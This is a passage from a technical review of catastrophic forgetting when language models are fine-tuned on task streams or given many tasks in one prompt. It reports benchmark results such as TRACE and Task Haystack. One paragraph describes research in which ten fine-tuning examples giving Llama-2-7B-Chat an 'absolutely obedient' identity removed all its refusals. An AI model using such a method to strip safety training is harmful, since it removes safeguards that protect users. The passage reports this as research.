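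Output heads can make a bigger difference than any of the other methods. With BERT-base on the five datasets, sequential training with no protection against forgetting averaged 67.6% in Mehta and colleagues' experiments, where the model knew the task, and 18.4% on the original benchmark, where it didn't. Other training details also differed, but the gap is consistent with Hussain and colleagues' findings.

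Some versions of replay depend on task boundaries, but not all do. Korte and colleagues call replay the strongest case of a method that depends on them, because the boundaries decide which examples enter and leave the store. This is true of the version that Mehta and colleagues used, which keeps one example per class for each task. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues store examples as they arrive, which requires no boundaries.

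### Learning without boundaries

In task-free learning, the model trains on a data stream that doesn't mark where tasks begin and end. Plain fine-tuning and simple replay can work in this setting without changes. Other methods try to detect the task boundaries.

Han and colleagues' method, FiUni, does this by comparing each new batch of data with earlier ones. It runs the batch through the pretrained model and finds the main directions in the resulting activations and gradients. It then measures how much these directions overlap with the ones it has stored, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their detection experiment, the method reused an existing set of added weights if the overlap was at least 0.85, expanded the closest set if it was between 0.65 and 0.85, and created a new set if it was below 0.65. To avoid reacting to noise, it reuses or creates a set only after two batches in a row give the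 same result.

The changes FiUni detected didn't always match the borders between datasets. When the stream moved from Yelp reviews to Amazon reviews, it kept the same weights, which seems reasonable because both tasks involve predicting ratings. In the middle of a film-review dataset, it expanded a set although the task hadn't changed. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, it averaged 76.0% on the long stream, compared with 74.2% for the best boundary-aware method. With T5-Large, it scored 68.3%, compared with 70.0% for the best boundary-aware method without replay.

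An experimenter who uses a detector still has to decide what counts as a task. Korte and colleagues point out that the experimenter has to supply a criterion, and that different criteria produce different boundaries in the same data. Changing FiUni's two thresholds, for example, would change how many tasks it detects.

### The stream, the cut and the learner

Korte and colleagues propose describing an experiment at three levels. The stream is the data in order of arrival. The cut is how that stream is divided into tasks. The learner is the model, including its starting weights, its update rule and any information it receives about the cut.

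Common terms such as "similar" mean different things when applied to the data stream, the tasks cut from it, and the model. In a stream of news stories sorted by date, stories from neighbouring days will usually be similar. Whether neighbouring tasks are similar depends on whether the stream is divided by week or by decade. Whether the model treats two tasks as similar depends on its internal representations, and therefore on its pretraining. A paper that reports more forgetting between "dissimilar tasks" could be using the term in any of these senses.

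If the learner never sees the task boundaries, moving them doesn't change the examples it receives or their order, so it ends with the same weights and the same loss on every example. Its forgetting score can still change, because the boundaries determine when the first measurement takes place and which examples are grouped together.

Here is an invented example. A model trains once through four equal blocks of data, and its accuracy on each block changes as follows:

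| | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 80 | | | |
| After B | 60 | 80 | | |
| After C | 55 | 70 | 80 | |
| After D | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

If each block is a task, the three earlier tasks lose 30, 20 and 10 points, and backward transfer is −20. If A and B form one task and C and D another, the first task scores 70 when the model finishes it and 55 at the end, so backward transfer is −15. This score leaves out the 20 points the model lost on A while learning B, because that loss happened within a single task. If A is one task and B, C and D are another, backward transfer is −30.

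The model is the same in each case, and its final accuracy over all the examples is 65%. Even the usual final average can change, because it gives every task equal weight. In the last division, A counts for half of the score instead of a quarter, so the average drops to 60%.

The prediction holds only if the cut has no effect on training, but the cut often does affect training, even when the model receives no signal. If the training code makes several passes over each task, the cut determines which examples are repeated together. The cut also affects training if the learning rate restarts with each task, or if training on a task stops once its validation score levels off.

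### Experiments that move the boundaries

Korte and colleagues tested the effect of the cut with two small networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher's weights moved along a smooth path, so the function it computed changed gradually. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs at 5, 10 or 50 points along the path. Each run divided 10,000 training examples evenly among the segments, giving 2,000, 1,000 or 200 per segment, and the student made ten passes over each segment.

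The researchers tested the student on every segment after it had trained on the whole stream. When they cut the stream into more segments, the student did worse on the parts least like the end of the stream and better on the parts most like the end, even when those parts came early. Presenting 50 segments in reverse order reversed the pattern of errors, and shuffling them removed it.

This shows that how researchers divide a changing stream can affect what a model retains. It doesn't test the prediction about a learner that isn't given the divisions, because changing the number of segments also changed the training data. The student learned from one version of the teacher per segment, so it had either five or 50 versions to learn from.

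In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on real data, though it was network traffic rather than text. They took 40 weeks of records from a Czech internet provider and trained a transformer to predict the next ten minutes of activity at 100 addresses. They divided the same records into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days.

In the results below, error is the mean squared error multiplied by 1,000, and positive backward transfer still means improvement.

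| Method | Error: 9 days | 30 days | 44 days | Backward transfer: 9 days | 30 days | 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.36 | 0.10 | −5.65 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 1.67 | 0.45 | −1.95 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| LwF | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

With 9-day or 30-day tasks, plain fine-tuning appears to cause almost no forgetting. With 44-day tasks, its forgetting score rises from about 0.1 to 5.71. EWC has the highest error of the four methods with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks.

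Korte and colleagues cite this experiment as consistent with their prediction, but it isn't a clean test. Plain fine-tuning ignores the task boundaries, so its error should have stayed the same, but it nearly tripled between the 30-day and 44-day cuts. This is probably because the cut also affected training. Filat and colleagues divided the target values in each task by the largest value in that task's training data, so a new cut changed the numbers the model had to predict. They also used validation loss to decide when to lower the learning rate and when to stop training.

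Filat and colleagues also propose a way to check a cut before training any model. They shift each boundary by up to a day and measure how much the differences between tasks change. The 9-day cut was the most fragile by this measure, and the 44-day cut was the most stable. But the check doesn't predict which cuts will give similar scores. The 30-day and 44-day versions were the closest pair on a related measure of distance between cuts, although their errors differed widely.

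### What benchmarks specify

Korte and colleagues reviewed 14 benchmarks and training set-ups from image classification, robotics and language modelling to see how much of this their designers report. All of them fix whether the model is told the task and whether it receives a signal at task boundaries, although the papers don't always say so. Far fewer give any measure of how similar the tasks are or how wide a range of data each covers. A single task can be telling two handwritten digits apart in one benchmark and a whole instruction-tuning dataset in another.

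Benchmarks also often leave out the order of tasks. Many image benchmarks specify only how to split the data, and each study then draws its own random order. As a result, two papers can report results on the same benchmark after training on different task sequences.

TRACE, one of the language benchmarks in the review, fixes the order of its datasets and identifies the task in its prompts, but it doesn't specify how similar the datasets are. In their study of continued pretraining, which the review also covers, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) do grade their two changes of corpus, one as weak and the other as strong.

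Korte and colleagues find the usual labels for corpus shift too coarse. A "temporal" shift may cover a month or a decade, and a change of subject may be to a neighbouring field or an unrelated one. Some stages of training change the objective as well as the data, such as the move from next-token prediction to training on human preferences. A drop in scores measured across that boundary could come from either change. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the same objective when they switch corpora.

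## When the model is fine-tuned on one task after another

Chen and colleagues assumed that a stream of tasks barely affects a capable model. If that's true, a model that has just learned several tasks should still do well at everything else it could do before. Most task-incremental benchmarks can't measure this because they only cover the tasks in the stream.

*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether fine-tuning harms abilities that the tasks don't teach. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on five writing tasks in a row: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining how sentences relate, and writing headlines. They then tested general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. LLaMA-7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice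 knowledge test, and from 58.7% to 40.4% on reasoning. BLOOMZ-7.1B, a multilingual model, fell from 48.8% to 33.1% on reading comprehension.

MMLU questions have four options, so LLaMA's final score was about what guessing would give. This 25% guessing level also explains why larger BLOOMZ models seemed to forget more. The smallest one started at only 27.2%, so its score had little room to fall. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that had already been trained on 52,000 varied instructions, declined less, from 60.1% to 53.7% on reasoning. Luo and colleagues used only one task order. Their models were also weak even for 2023, so a defender of the few-shot premise could reply that it applies to more capable few-shot learners.

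### TRACE and the losses outside the stream

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, built a harder stream for chat models. They wanted datasets that most models hadn't already trained on, and gave each task 5,000 training examples. The tasks come in a fixed order:

1. C-STANCE: judge the stance of a Chinese social media post.
2. FOMC: classify statements about monetary policy as hawkish or dovish.
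3. MeetingBank: summarise city council meetings.
4. Py150: write the next line of a Python program.
5. ScienceQA: answer school science questions, with an explanation.
6. NumGLUE-cm: solve arithmetic problems, giving only the number.
7. NumGLUE-ds: solve a second set of arithmetic problems, again giving only the number.
8. 20Minuten: simplify German-language news articles.

Besides backward transfer, Wang and colleagues measure the change in three broader abilities since the starting checkpoint. Each measure has the form

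$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(R_{t,i} - R_{0,i}\right),$$

where $R_{0,i}$ is the starting checkpoint's score on test $i$ and $R_{t,i}$ is the score after $t$ tasks. None of the $M$ tests belongs to the stream. General ability covers six standard tests. For instruction following and safety, GPT-4 compares the trained model's answers with the original model's. The safety prompts all concern hateful speech.

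The researchers ran five models with 7 or 13 billion parameters: two Llama-2 chat models, two Vicuna models and one Baichuan2 model. These are the general-ability scores for Llama-2 before and after fine-tuning all its weights on the eight tasks:

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.6 | 46.4 | 54.6 | 41.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.1 | 3.5 | 43.1 | 2.1 |
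| BBH (reasoning) | 40.2 | 30.1 | 49.7 | 19.5 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | 23.5 | 33.2 | 27.7 | 32.3 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 70.6 | 77.9 | 81.5 | 82.1 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 76.2 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 77.2 |
| Average change | | −2.6 | | −13.3 |

The 7B model lost nearly all its school mathematics, but gains in reading and other languages meant that its average changed by only −2.6. All five models finished below 5% on GSM8K. (The paper's abstract gives the 13B model's starting score as 28.8%, not 43.1%, but the drop is large either way.) Instruction following also declined markedly. GPT-4 judged most pairs of answers to be tied on safety.

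Replay stopped the 13B model from forgetting earlier tasks, as measured by backward transfer, but didn't preserve its ability to solve math problems. When Wang and colleagues mixed in 10% of the earlier data along with some general instructions, backward transfer improved from −7.0 to 0.4, yet the model's GSM8K score still ended at 3.0%.

Smaller training sets didn't help either. The 7B model's backward transfer was −19 with 500 examples per task, compared with −8.3 with 5,000. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a model that needs little data will also forget little.

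Part of the mathematics loss may come from a change in how the models answer. GSM8K problems usually require several steps, and the prompts encourage the model to write them out, but the two arithmetic tasks in the stream teach it to give only a number. Reasoning scores rose after ScienceQA, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other tasks. When Wang and colleagues added written reasoning to the training answers, the 7B model scored 12.7 points higher on GSM8K than with ordinary sequential training. The 13B model's loss on MMLU is harder to explain this way, because that test compares the probabilities of the possible answers and doesn't depend on what the model writes.

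### Forgetting that further training can undo

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the stream with a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The newer model also forgot, but its scores didn't fall steadily. The table shows its scores on the finance task, FOMC, through the rest of the stream, with ordinary fine-tuning and with the bottom three layers (those nearest the input) frozen.

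| After training on | All layers trained | Bottom three layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| FOMC itself | 71.3% | 69.6% |
| MeetingBank | 29.8% | 62.1% |
| Py150 | 37.1% | 64.3% |
| ScienceQA | 0.0% | 58.3% |
| NumGLUE-cm | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| NumGLUE-ds | 66.6% | 67.4% |
| 20Minuten | 56.4% | 64.7% |

The finance score dropped to zero after the fifth task and came back to 62.4% after the sixth. The arithmetic problems in the sixth task can't have retaught the model about monetary policy, so it must have retained what it needed for the finance task through the fifth task.

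The scoring method may explain why the finance score fell to zero after ScienceQA. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), a more recent paper that uses TRACE, an answer to the finance task counts only if it matches the reference exactly. A model that had learned from ScienceQA to add an explanation would score zero even if it chose the right label every time. The stance task is scored the same way, and its score also fell to exactly zero after ScienceQA, then recovered to 41.8% at the next stage.

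Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting". They argue that most of the drop comes from losing what they call task alignment, the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a task, rather than the knowledge itself. To test this, they pretrained a small model on facts, such as birthdays and employers, about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

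Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained this model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and even at the end of training on the new people, they could still recover 96%. If the model had lost the facts, retraining it on other people's birthdays couldn't have restored them.

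A more worrying example involves safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every request in a set of harmful prompts. After Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on ten examples designed to give it a new identity as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none of the requests. Fine-tuning it on another ten examples, all of refusals, brought the refusal rate back to about 99%.

An analysis of the weights motivated the layer-freezing experiments. In the invented-people experiment, the first 150 steps on the new task changed the weights in much the same directions as learning the original task had, which suggested that these steps were undoing the earlier learning. Later steps moved the weights in different directions, especially in the bottom layers. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to as much as 44%. Elastic weight consolidation reached at most 13%,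 while replaying a fifth of the old data reached 77%.

On TRACE, freezing the bottom three layers raised the final average from 47.4% to 53.2%. But ScienceQA ended at 23.9% with or without freezing, down from 59.3% just after the unfrozen model learned it. This drop could be real loss or another change in answer format. The detailed scores may also contain errors, since two of the freezing runs list identical C-STANCE scores at seven consecutive stages, which looks like a copying mistake.

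Freezing works less well when the stream teaches new facts. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ten batches of 1,000 facts. At the end, it could recall 62.5% of them with ordinary training, 70.9% if they froze one layer after the first batch, and 51.5% if they froze six layers from the start. Apparently, a model needs to update its bottom layers to store new facts, but not when it is mostly relearning how to answer.

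### Damage to in-context learning

A test can also miss forgetting if it prompts the model in only one way. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested models zero-shot, with an instruction alone, and in context, with five worked examples in the prompt. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models (two sizes of Llama 2, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) on three streams of tasks, one for classification, one for text generation and one mixed. They measured forgetting with four general tests that were not in the streams.

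In-context performance fell more than zero-shot performance in all 12 combinations of model and stream, with average losses of 10.7 and 3.5 points respectively. For example, after the classification stream, Llama-2-7B's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell 10.5 points with only the instruction and 34.7 points with examples as well. Adding examples now lowered its score from 47.4% to 24.2%.

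This result challenges the 2023 argument, which depends on models being few-shot learners. Fine-tuning on a stream of tasks can damage that ability.

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. When a model does a task from examples, a small number of its attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) carry a signal about which task it is doing. The researchers average the output of each of the ten most influential heads over many prompts, and call the sum of these averages a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal activations can lead the model to do the task.

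They used function vectors to test whether the fine-tuned models had lost their old abilities or were just not using them. In one set of tests, adding the original model's vector for HellaSwag raised the fine-tuned model's score by an average of 7.3 points. In another, subtracting the vector for the most recently learned task raised a HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. Neither step changes any weights, so the fine-tuned models must have kept at least part of the old ability. The gains are somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers tried the added vector at five layers and reported the best result.

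Their remedy penalises changes in the chosen heads during training and keeps the model's predictions close to those it makes with the function vector added. With Llama-2-7B on the classification stream, this raised the final in-context average from 27.7 to 53.2, close to the original model's 54.4. The model still learned the new tasks, so learning them doesn't have to cause the damage.

### When the impact is small

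Some sequential fine-tuning does very little harm. In Jiang and colleagues' classification stream, the models lost at most 2.3 points on the tasks they had just learned, and Mistral-7B improved slightly. In the generation stream, the models lost 5.6 to 7.9 points.

The learning rate strongly affects how much general ability a model loses. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a large mathematics dataset and saw substantial losses in general ability at a learning rate of 0.00002. At a quarter of that rate, the average on general tests fell by only 2.7 points, and freezing the bottom layer reduced the drop to 0.8 points. Fine-tuning on code at the lower rate raised the general average by 2.6 points.

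The training method also matters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with three new tasks: mathematics, science questions and using software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at the same accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on six older benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop in the older scores.

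Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training shifts the model's outputs. They measure the shift with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

In an invented example, a model has to name an even digit. It answers 2 with probability 0.6, 4 with probability 0.2, and an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards any even digit can keep the model's original 3:1 ratio of 2s to 4s and end at 0.75 for 2 and 0.25 for 4. With the new model as $P$ and the old one as $Q$, the divergence is 0.22. If the model is instead trained on a supervised dataset in which every answer happens to be 4, it learns to say 4 every time, and the divergence is 1.61. Both trained models are always right, but the supervised model has moved much further from the original.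 Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning ends at the always-correct distribution closest to the original model.

They measured KL divergence only on prompts from the new task, and it still predicted how much the models forgot elsewhere. A curve fitted to it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image network, where they could train to completion and repeat the experiment many times, it accounted for 96%. (The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the higher figure in its summary.)

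The small network also let them check whether reinforcement learning itself was responsible. They found the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the protection seems to come from training on answers close to those a model would already give.

Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, found a similar pattern across 23 datasets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each, using the same amount of text, and measured the average change in score on five benchmarks of science, general knowledge and code. The more the model's outputs shifted, the more it forgot, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between the shift and the change in score. They describe all 23 as mathematics datasets, although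 one of their three groups of datasets contains code and general instructions.

Datasets differ in many ways, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the shift causes the forgetting. In a second experiment, Koh and colleagues controlled for some of these differences by pairing one set of mathematics problems with three kinds of answer: long reasoning written by the model DeepSeek-R1, R1's final solutions without the reasoning, and correct solutions that the Qwen model had written itself. Training Qwen on its own solutions caused the smallest shift, improved its mathematics and preserved its coding. Training it on R1's long reasoning gave the worst results in both subjects. The answers still differed in length and style, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the shift.

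The two papers calculate KL divergence in opposite directions. Koh and colleagues put the fine-tuned model first, while Shenfeld and colleagues' main measure puts the original first. In the small image network, both directions worked well, accounting for 93% and 96% of the variation. Neither paper tests a long stream of tasks, since each model learns only one new dataset or mixture.

The losses from one round of fine-tuning can also be modest. When Koh and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train three small Qwen models on science, tool use and medicine, the average score on 14 older tests fell from 42.8 to 40.5. Having a slightly larger Qwen model rewrite the training answers in its own words roughly halved the loss and also improved the new skills.

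### Small weight changes and large behavioural ones

The 2023 premise concerns weights, but the size of weight changes predicts forgetting poorly. Shenfeld and colleagues measured these changes in their image network in three ways. The measures accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, far less than KL divergence did. Some networks changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after changing only a little.

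That fits the role of curvature described earlier, where the same small step does more damage in a direction in which the loss rises steeply. Depth can add to the problem. Zheng and colleagues analyse a simplified network of $L$ layers, in which fine-tuning changes each layer's weights by at most $\epsilon$ and the weights themselves have size at most $\delta$. For an input of size 1, the output can change by up to

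$$L\,\epsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}.$$

This is an upper limit, and real changes may be much smaller. But it shows how tiny changes in every layer could add up to a large change at the output.

The number of weights that change does not explain forgetting any better. Earlier work had argued that reinforcement learning alters only a small fraction of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning alters most of them. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this could explain the difference in forgetting, and traced the pattern to bfloat16, a number format that rounds away very small updates. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the updates were no longer confined to a few weights, and the models performed the same.

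"Marginal impact" fairly describes the effect of reinforcement learning, supervised training on answers the model might have written itself, and some fine-tuning at low learning rates. It doesn't describe ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a varied stream like TRACE, and a small dataset doesn't guarantee safety, as the ten identity examples show. The models these researchers fine-tuned all have 13 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2024 or earlier, so the largest models of 2026 may be more robust.

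A weaker version of the premise holds. Much of what a model seems to forget during a stream of tasks is still in its weights, and a little further training can often recover it. That would matter to a developer who plans to keep training the model, but it doesn't help someone who is using the model in the meantime and getting wrong answers to, say, finance questions.

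## When tasks appear only in the prompt

The few-shot premise can also mean that tasks appear only in the prompt and the model's weights are never updated for them. The claim that language models are few-shot learners goes back to Brown and colleagues' 2020 paper on GPT-3. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) summarise the result cautiously, saying that prompting in some cases came close to earlier fine-tuned models or matched them.

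Prompts have since grown far beyond GPT-3's 100 examples. *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack* (Xu, Ye and Ren, 2024) cites experiments in which putting up to 2,000 examples of a single task into the prompt was competitive with fine-tuning. It also cites a set of classification tasks, each with 20 or more classes, on which the long-context models of the time still struggled. Prompting can therefore replace fine-tuning for many tasks, but not all.

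### Why separate prompts give zero backward transfer

Suppose a developer runs a stream of $T$ tasks through a model whose weights $\theta$ stay fixed. Each task $j$ has its own prompt $p_j$, which contains an instruction and some examples, and the developer starts a fresh context for every question. The model's accuracy on task $j$ then depends only on $\theta$ and $p_j$. Call it $A_j(\theta, p_j)$. Since neither input changes after stage $j$, the accuracy matrix has

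$$R_{i,j} = A_j(\theta, p_j) \quad \text{for every stage } i \ge j.$$

The final score on each task therefore equals the score just after the model first saw its examples, and backward transfer is

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\bigl(A_j(\theta,p_j) - A_j(\theta,p_j)\bigr) = 0.$$

Here is an invented example. Before a task's turn comes, the model gets only the instruction.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
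|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stream | 60 | 55 | 70 |
| After stage 1 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| After stage 2 | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| After stage 3 | 80 | 75 | 85 |

Each column changes once, when the task's examples enter the prompt, and then stays constant. Forward transfer is also zero if the baseline is the score with the instruction alone. Random sampling of answers could make scores vary between runs, but task order would not cause that variation.

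A model that guessed every answer would get the same perfect backward transfer, so running the three tasks as a stream adds no information about retention. The only informative number is the final average, 80, which the developer could get by testing the tasks separately in any order.

The setup also gives the model a lot of help, because someone has to keep all the prompts and choose the right one for each question. This makes it task-incremental learning in the strict sense, with examples of every task stored permanently. Like training a separate network for each task, it rules out forgetting.

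### Sixteen tasks in one prompt

The order of tasks can matter again once they share a context. A personal assistant that runs all day, for example, may have to return to a job from the morning after several unrelated ones. Xu and colleagues built a test of this called Lifelong ICL (in-context learning). They join a set of classification tasks in random order into one long prompt, with an instruction and a few examples for each task. To test a task, they repeat its instruction at the end, followed by a new input.

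Their evaluation, Task Haystack, compares the model's accuracy with this long prompt to its accuracy with only the tested task's examples. The examples are the same in both cases, so any loss comes from the surrounding material. The researchers use five random task orders and five random draws of examples, so each task and order has five accuracies with the long prompt and five with the short one. The model passes a task in a given order unless a t-test at the 5% level finds the long-prompt accuracies significantly worse. The pass rate is the share of passes over all tasks and orders, which is 80 comparisons for 16 tasks.

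These are some of the results for 16 tasks with eight examples per class, which make a prompt of about 32,000 tokens:

| Model | Accuracy, tested task alone | Accuracy, all 16 tasks in the prompt | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 89.1% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 77.9% | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.3% | 74.2% | 47.5% |
| Command-R-35B | 80.5% | 75.3% | 41.2% |
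| Yi-6B | 75.5% | 57.7% | 38.8% |

If the extra tasks made no difference, the t-test would still flag about 2.5% of comparisons as worse by chance, so a model should pass about 97% of the time. All of these models pass far less often. GPT-4o and Gemini are unusual because the extra tasks raised their average accuracy but significantly lowered their accuracy on some individual tasks. An average over the stream would have hidden those losses.

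A high pass rate can also mislead. With two examples per class, one version of Llama-2-7B passed every comparison, but its accuracy on a single task was only 49.8%, so it had little accuracy to lose. The t-test will also miss small losses with five runs on each side.

### Distraction, recency and length

To find out why the extra tasks hurt, Xu and colleagues changed the prompt in several ways, using Mistral-7B and a fine-tuned relative, FILM-7B, with 16 tasks and four examples per class. With all the tasks in the prompt, Mistral lost 3.8 points and FILM lost 4.2.

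| Control | What comes before the question | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | All 16 tasks, then the tested task's examples again | Recency: does it help to see the examples last? |
| Random | Unrelated essays, then the tested task's examples | Distraction by irrelevant text |
| Repeat | The tested task's examples, over and over | Length, with no distraction |
| Remove | Only the other 15 tasks | Whether the model was using the examples at all |
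| Paraphrase | All 16 tasks, then a reworded instruction | Whether the model depends on matching the wording |

Replay recovered 1.6 of the 3.8 points Mistral lost and 2.9 of the 4.2 FILM lost, so distance from the question explains only part of the loss. Distraction also matters, because unrelated essays lowered accuracy even though the examples came right before the question. Accuracy also fell by 1.3 points for Mistral and 3.1 for FILM when the prompt contained only the right examples repeated, so long inputs seem to lower accuracy somewhat whatever they contain.

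The models did use the examples, since removing them lowered accuracy by another 3.3 and 4.1 points. But accuracy also dropped when the researchers reworded the instruction, which suggests that the models found the right examples partly by matching identical text.

Mistral still scored 3.4 points higher with the other 15 tasks in its prompt than with no examples. This is forward transfer without any change to the weights.

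Some of the 16 tasks were probably familiar from pretraining, so Xu and colleagues separated out the tasks on which four examples per class worked significantly better than one, meaning that the model was learning from the prompt. Mistral passed 36.0% of comparisons on those tasks and 81.8% on the rest. Ten of the 12 models in this analysis showed the same pattern, although GPT-4o showed the reverse (96.7% and 76.0%). For most models, the overall pass rate therefore understates how easily they lose what they have just learned from examples.

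All these models date from 2023 or 2024, and the strongest already lost little performance. The scores are therefore more useful as a guide to running such a test than for predicting how a model from late 2026 would do. The tasks are also all English classification with clear boundaries, and the prompts stop at 32,000 tokens, well below many of the models' context limits.

### A theory of interference in the prompt

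Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analyse a much simpler model in which they can calculate the interference exactly. Each task $t$ has a hidden weight vector $w_t$. Each example pairs an input $x$, drawn from a normal distribution, with an output $y = \langle w_t, x\rangle$. For each task in turn, the prompt gives $M$ examples and then a question about that task. It ends with one more question about an earlier task.

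The model is a single attention layer that can look back but not ahead. It also lacks softmax, the operation that lets a normal transformer concentrate on some tokens and nearly ignore others. After $t$ tasks, it predicts

$$\hat{y}_t = x^\top \Gamma^{-1}\,\frac{1}{t(M+1)}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\sum_{i=1}^{M} x_{s,i}\,y_{s,i},$$

where $\Gamma$ is a matrix fixed by pretraining. The sum treats every example so far alike, whichever task it belongs to. When the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the prompts are long both in pretraining and at test time, the prediction comes down to

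$$\hat{y}_t \approx x^\top\,\frac{w_1 + \dots + w_t}{t}.$$

The model's output is the average of all the tasks that have appeared so far in the prompt, which by the end includes all $T$ tasks.

Li and colleagues define forgetting as $F_t = \mathbb{E}[(\hat{Y}_t - \hat{y}_t)^2]$, where $\hat{y}_t$ is the prediction just after task $t$ and $\hat{Y}_t$ is the prediction for the same input at the end. In the long-prompt case this is the squared distance between two averages:

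$$F_t \approx \left\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} w_s - \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} w_s \right\rVert^2.$$

The main result is the exact version for prompts of any length. It has one part that comes from having few examples and shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, and another that comes from differences between the tasks and doesn't shrink with more examples per task.

The definition measures a change in the prediction, although Li and colleagues describe it as an increase in error. In an invented case with one input, three tasks have weights 1, −1 and −1, and the model's weight is their running average, which goes from 1 to 0 to −1/3. On task 1, the model's squared error rises from 0 to 1.78, and $F_1$ is also 1.78. On task 2, the model's weight moves from 0 to −1/3, closer to the correct −1, so its squared error falls from 1 to 0.44. But $F_2$ is 0.11, so the definition counts this change as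 forgetting, while a measure based on accuracy, like backward transfer, would count it as an improvement.

Li and colleagues also write that forgetting gets worse when later tasks resemble the earlier one, but their formula doesn't support this. If all the tasks are identical, the two averages are the same and long prompts cause no forgetting.

Under the most restrictive assumption, nothing in the prompt identifies which task the final question belongs to, so the model has to apply one averaged rule to every question and cannot keep two conflicting tasks apart. Xu and colleagues repeat the instruction before each test input, and larger models can give more weight to the examples that match it. This may be why most of their models lost only a few points instead of averaging the tasks together.

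Real transformers show some of the predicted effects. Li and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on similar regression tasks. On the later tasks in a prompt, its error rose as they added examples, peaked at around three per task, and then fell. Rød and colleagues trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions and switched from one kind to the other within a prompt. The quadratic predictions were worse when a larger number of linear examples came first. Extra quadratic examples after the switch reduced the error, but each one helped less than the one before.

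How well a model handled a sequence of tasks in its prompt also depended partly on the order of tasks in its training. Models trained on linear functions and then on quadratic ones recovered fastest after a switch to quadratic examples, while models trained on a random mixture recovered worst.

Li and colleagues also tested a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by putting examples of film-review sentiment into the prompt, followed by examples of news topics. With one example of each, accuracy on sentiment fell from 93.4% before the news examples to 47.2% after them. With $M = 19$ examples of each, it fell from 92.2% to 53.6%. Both final scores are near chance, since the sentiment task has two classes. With one example of each, accuracy on the news task was also lower after the sentiment examples (58.0%) than on its own (73.6%), but this difference disappeared at $M = 19$.

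This loss is far bigger than any in Task Haystack, but it comes from a small model and a single pair of tasks. It shows that frozen weights don't guarantee retention, though it is a poor guide to how much a frontier model would forget.

### Frozen weights with a growing memory

Many AI agents keep their memories and skills outside the model, so the agent as a whole can change with every task while the weights stay frozen.

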